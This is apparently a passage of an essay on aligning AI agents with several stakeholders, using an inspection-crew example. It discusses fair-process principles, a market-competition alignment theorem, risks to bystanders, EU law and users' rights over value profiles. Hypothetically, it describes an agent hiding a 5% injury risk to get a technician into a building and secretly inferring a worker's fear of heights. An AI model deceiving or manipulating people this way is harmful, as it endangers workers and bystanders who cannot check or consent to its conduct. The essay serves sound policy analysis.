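In *A matter of principle?* (2025), Iason Gabriel and Geoff Keeling argue that AI systems should be aligned with public principles that come from a fair process, in which people who disagree about values can all press their claims. They reject the idea that a system is aligned if it does what its user intends, or if it is helpful, honest and harmless. In their view, neither standard gives enough guidance when several parties are involved or justifies the system's conduct to everyone it affects.

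On this account, the manager has a claim to efficient work, but the technician has a claim not to be injured for it, so the manager's authority to configure the agent doesn't settle which setting it should use. The philosopher John Rawls proposed testing fairness by asking what people would accept if they didn't know which position they would occupy. The faster setting saves about four hours of work per additional injury. Someone who might be the technician would have good reason to refuse that exchange, but might accept a higher risk to reach a trapped person.

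Critics can reply that people also disagree about which processes are fair, so the original dispute may return as a dispute about procedure. Real people haven't consented to a principle just because imaginary people would agree to it. A designer also can't work out from a principle such as "do not expose colleagues to unreasonable risk" whether to set the agent at two minutes per point or three. A fair process may work best for ruling out settings that nobody could justify to the person at risk, while the people who know the work choose the exact number.

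### A market of competing agents

In a market, people might not need to agree on a profile, because they could leave providers that served them badly. Collina, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Personalization Aids Pluralistic Alignment Under Competition*, analyse when this would work. In their model, each provider wants to influence what users do, as a drug manufacturer might want its diagnostic system to recommend the company's drugs. Providers first commit to how their agents will converse. Each user then picks the provider that is best for them, talks to its agent and acts.

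The main result needs two conditions. Each provider's payoff must be a sum of separate parts, one for each user's action. Each user's interests must also be close to a weighted sum of what the providers want from that user, with no negative weights:

user's payoff ≈ weight₁ × provider 1's aim for this user + weight₂ × provider 2's aim for this user + … + a constant

No single provider has to share the user's interests. For example, one drug company may overrate its pills and another its injections, but some mixture of their aims has to match what the patient needs.

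If providers can treat each user differently, then in any stable outcome every user does about as well as they would with a perfectly aligned agent that knew only what all the providers know. The proof is by contradiction. If some user did worse than this, any provider could win that user over with a better agent, even if no one else changed what they were doing. Because the user's payoff is a positive mixture of the providers' aims, a gain for the user means a gain for at least one provider. That provider would have a reason to make the offer, so the original outcome wasn't stable.

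The result can fail if each provider has to offer everyone the same agent. Suppose Ann and Ben are each trying to pick the correct option out of 20. A correct choice is worth 1 to them, giving up 0.1, and a wrong choice 0. A random guess is worth only 0.05 on average, so without help they give up. Two providers know the answer. The first earns 1/3 if Ann is right and 2/3 if Ben gives up, and the second earns 1/3 if Ben is right and 2/3 if Ann gives up. If both providers stay silent, each earns 2/3. If either tells both people the answer, it earns only 1/3, so neither has a reason to speak, and Ann and Ben each get 0.1. With separate agents, the first provider gains by telling Ann and the second by telling Ben, so both people get 1.

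Collina and colleagues checked the conditions against American opinion surveys, treating demographic groups as users and language models as providers. Weighted mixtures of several models matched each group's answers better than the best single model did, and adding models improved the fit. But very conservative respondents were consistently the hardest ideological group to match. The models also weren't competing for users, and the test measured average errors, while the theorem depends on the largest errors.

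The model assumes that users can find out which provider serves them best, but Ellis and Huang's participants often could not, and people in Anthropic's market experiment did not seem to notice when they had a weaker agent. Users can't punish a provider by leaving if they can't tell that its agent is bad.

A more serious problem for teams is that each user's payoff in the model depends only on that user's own action, but the technician's safety depends on what the manager does. Providers competing for the manager's business have an incentive to offer an agent that produces more inspections per day, and the theorem does not account for the technician's injuries. Competition could protect technicians better if they helped choose the agent, or if the employer had to pay the full cost of injuries.

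### People who never chose the agent

An agent can affect people who don't use it, including the person trapped in the building and the neighbours whom the drone films on its way there. *When Single-User-Oriented LLM-based Assistants Involve Others* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) reviews 58 studies of assistants that were designed around one user but came to involve other people. It identifies 118 cases of risk and records the roles of the people involved in each. In 23 of the 123 roles, the person did not operate the assistant. Fifteen of these people were near its microphones or cameras or were exposed to what it did, and eight appeared in a user's emails, documents or other data.

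An agent with access to someone's messages and calendar can infer sensitive facts about that person's friends. In a crew, it could infer from the leader's messages that the technician is afraid of heights, and then use this when recommending who should go in. The technician might never learn that the agent had made this inference.

Protections lag behind the risks. Researchers had built or tested a response for 32 of the 118 cases, only suggested one for another 70, and recorded none for the other 16. The tested protections for bystanders mostly limit what an assistant captures, for example by filtering out other people's voices. One system for shared virtual reality crops images and asks the user, but not the people in the picture, for confirmation before uploading them. Visible signs of recording, real-time consent and a way for bystanders to opt out are still mostly proposals.

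These counts describe what researchers have studied, not how often people are harmed, and 24 of the cases are supported only by argument. The review also left out benefits. The trapped person would presumably be glad to be filmed, and requiring consent first would be absurd.

An agent can harm bystanders through its actions as well as through its data. The October 2026 Model Spec moved the rule about controlling side effects from the root level to the user level, so users can explicitly override it. Mowshowitz regrets the change but reports that Anthropic's Claude Opus judged it to make no practical difference, given what users could already do. Since side effects often fall on other people, there is a good argument for giving users less control over this rule than over an agent's tone.

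### What EU law requires

Several EU laws restrict how companies can infer a user's values and what they can do with them, but no EU law forbids matching an agent to those values.

Since February 2025, the AI Act has banned AI systems that use manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort people's behaviour, if this impairs their ability to make an informed decision and is likely to cause significant harm. It also bans harmful exploitation of vulnerabilities due to age, disability, or social or economic situation. An agent that knows a technician values loyalty could appeal to loyalty without breaking the ban on manipulation. If it also hid the 5% risk to get the technician inside, it could well break that ban. The Act also bans using biometric data, such as a face or voice, to sort people by inferred political opinions or religious beliefs.

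The Act imposes stricter duties on systems it classes as high-risk, including those that assign work based on people's behaviour or personal traits. An agent that sent the least cautious technician into the worst buildings would probably count as high-risk. The duties include human oversight and record-keeping. Chen and colleagues point out that, for some uses, the organisation must also assess the effects on the groups of people its system is likely to affect. The Act originally scheduled these duties to start in August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them, until December 2027 at the latest in cases like this one. The Act's bans do not depend on that timetable.

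The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers a value profile even if software guessed it. It gives special protection to data that reveal political opinions or religious or philosophical beliefs. In 2022 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that this includes data that reveal them only indirectly. A high score for tradition, which covers respect for religious customs, could therefore bring a profile under the stricter rules. A company would then need explicit consent or another specific exception. Consent is a weak basis at work. Employees may fear the consequences of refusing, so European data protection authorities generally doubt that they consent freely.

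Equality law applies to the results of using value profiles. EU employment rules prohibit discrimination based on characteristics such as age, religion, sex and ethnic origin. They also prohibit neutral-looking criteria that put one group at a particular disadvantage, unless the employer can show that the criterion is an appropriate and necessary means to a legitimate aim. If an agent gave the best assignments to people with low tradition scores, and these were mostly non-religious staff, the employer would have to justify this even if the agent never recorded anyone's religion.

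The most relevant law for the inspections is a 1989 directive that makes employers responsible for workers' safety in every aspect of their work. Its preamble states that safety should not be subordinated to purely economic considerations. The manager still has this duty if an agent makes the decision. A designer could build the duty into the agent as a minimum, such as three minutes per percentage point on inspections, which managers could raise but not lower. With that minimum, the agent would recommend the drone.

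### What a user should be able to see, correct and refuse

The agent should show the technician the facts first, then the priority its advice depended on and who set it. For example, it might report that it recommends going in because the manager set the rate at one minute per point, and that it would recommend the drone at any rate above 2.5 minutes per point. This is more useful than a general chart of the agent's values, which may make people rely less on its good advice as well as its bad advice.

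Users also need to know where each part of their profile came from. Chen and colleagues describe shared assistants in homes, care settings and vehicles that attributed one person's history to another. An entry marked "you told me this in March" is easier to check than an unexplained score. Who else can see the profile also affects what people disclose. People who shared an account edited their prompts, deleted their history or left out sensitive details. A technician whose manager can read the profile may likewise hide a fear that the agent needs to know about.

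Under the GDPR, people can ask to see the personal data a company holds about them and have errors corrected. Correcting an agent's profile of a user should change its later advice, which a designer can check by repeating the same decision before and after the correction. Users should also be able to mark a choice as an exception, so that the agent doesn't treat a choice made in a hurry as a lasting preference. They should not be able to edit the hazard estimate just because they dislike the advice. If the employer set the priority, the technician needs to be able to appeal to someone other than that manager.

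Anyone should be able to decline a personal profile and still get a usable agent with a published default. People would tire of exercising this right if the agent constantly asked for approval, so it should ask mainly when the profile would change a decision that matters. The technician must also be able to refuse the agent's advice. The 1989 directive protects workers from being penalised for leaving a place of serious, imminent and unavoidable danger. A 5% risk may not meet that standard, so the employer should have its own rule that a technician can always wait for the drone. The agent should not report the refusal to the manager as a lack of commitment.
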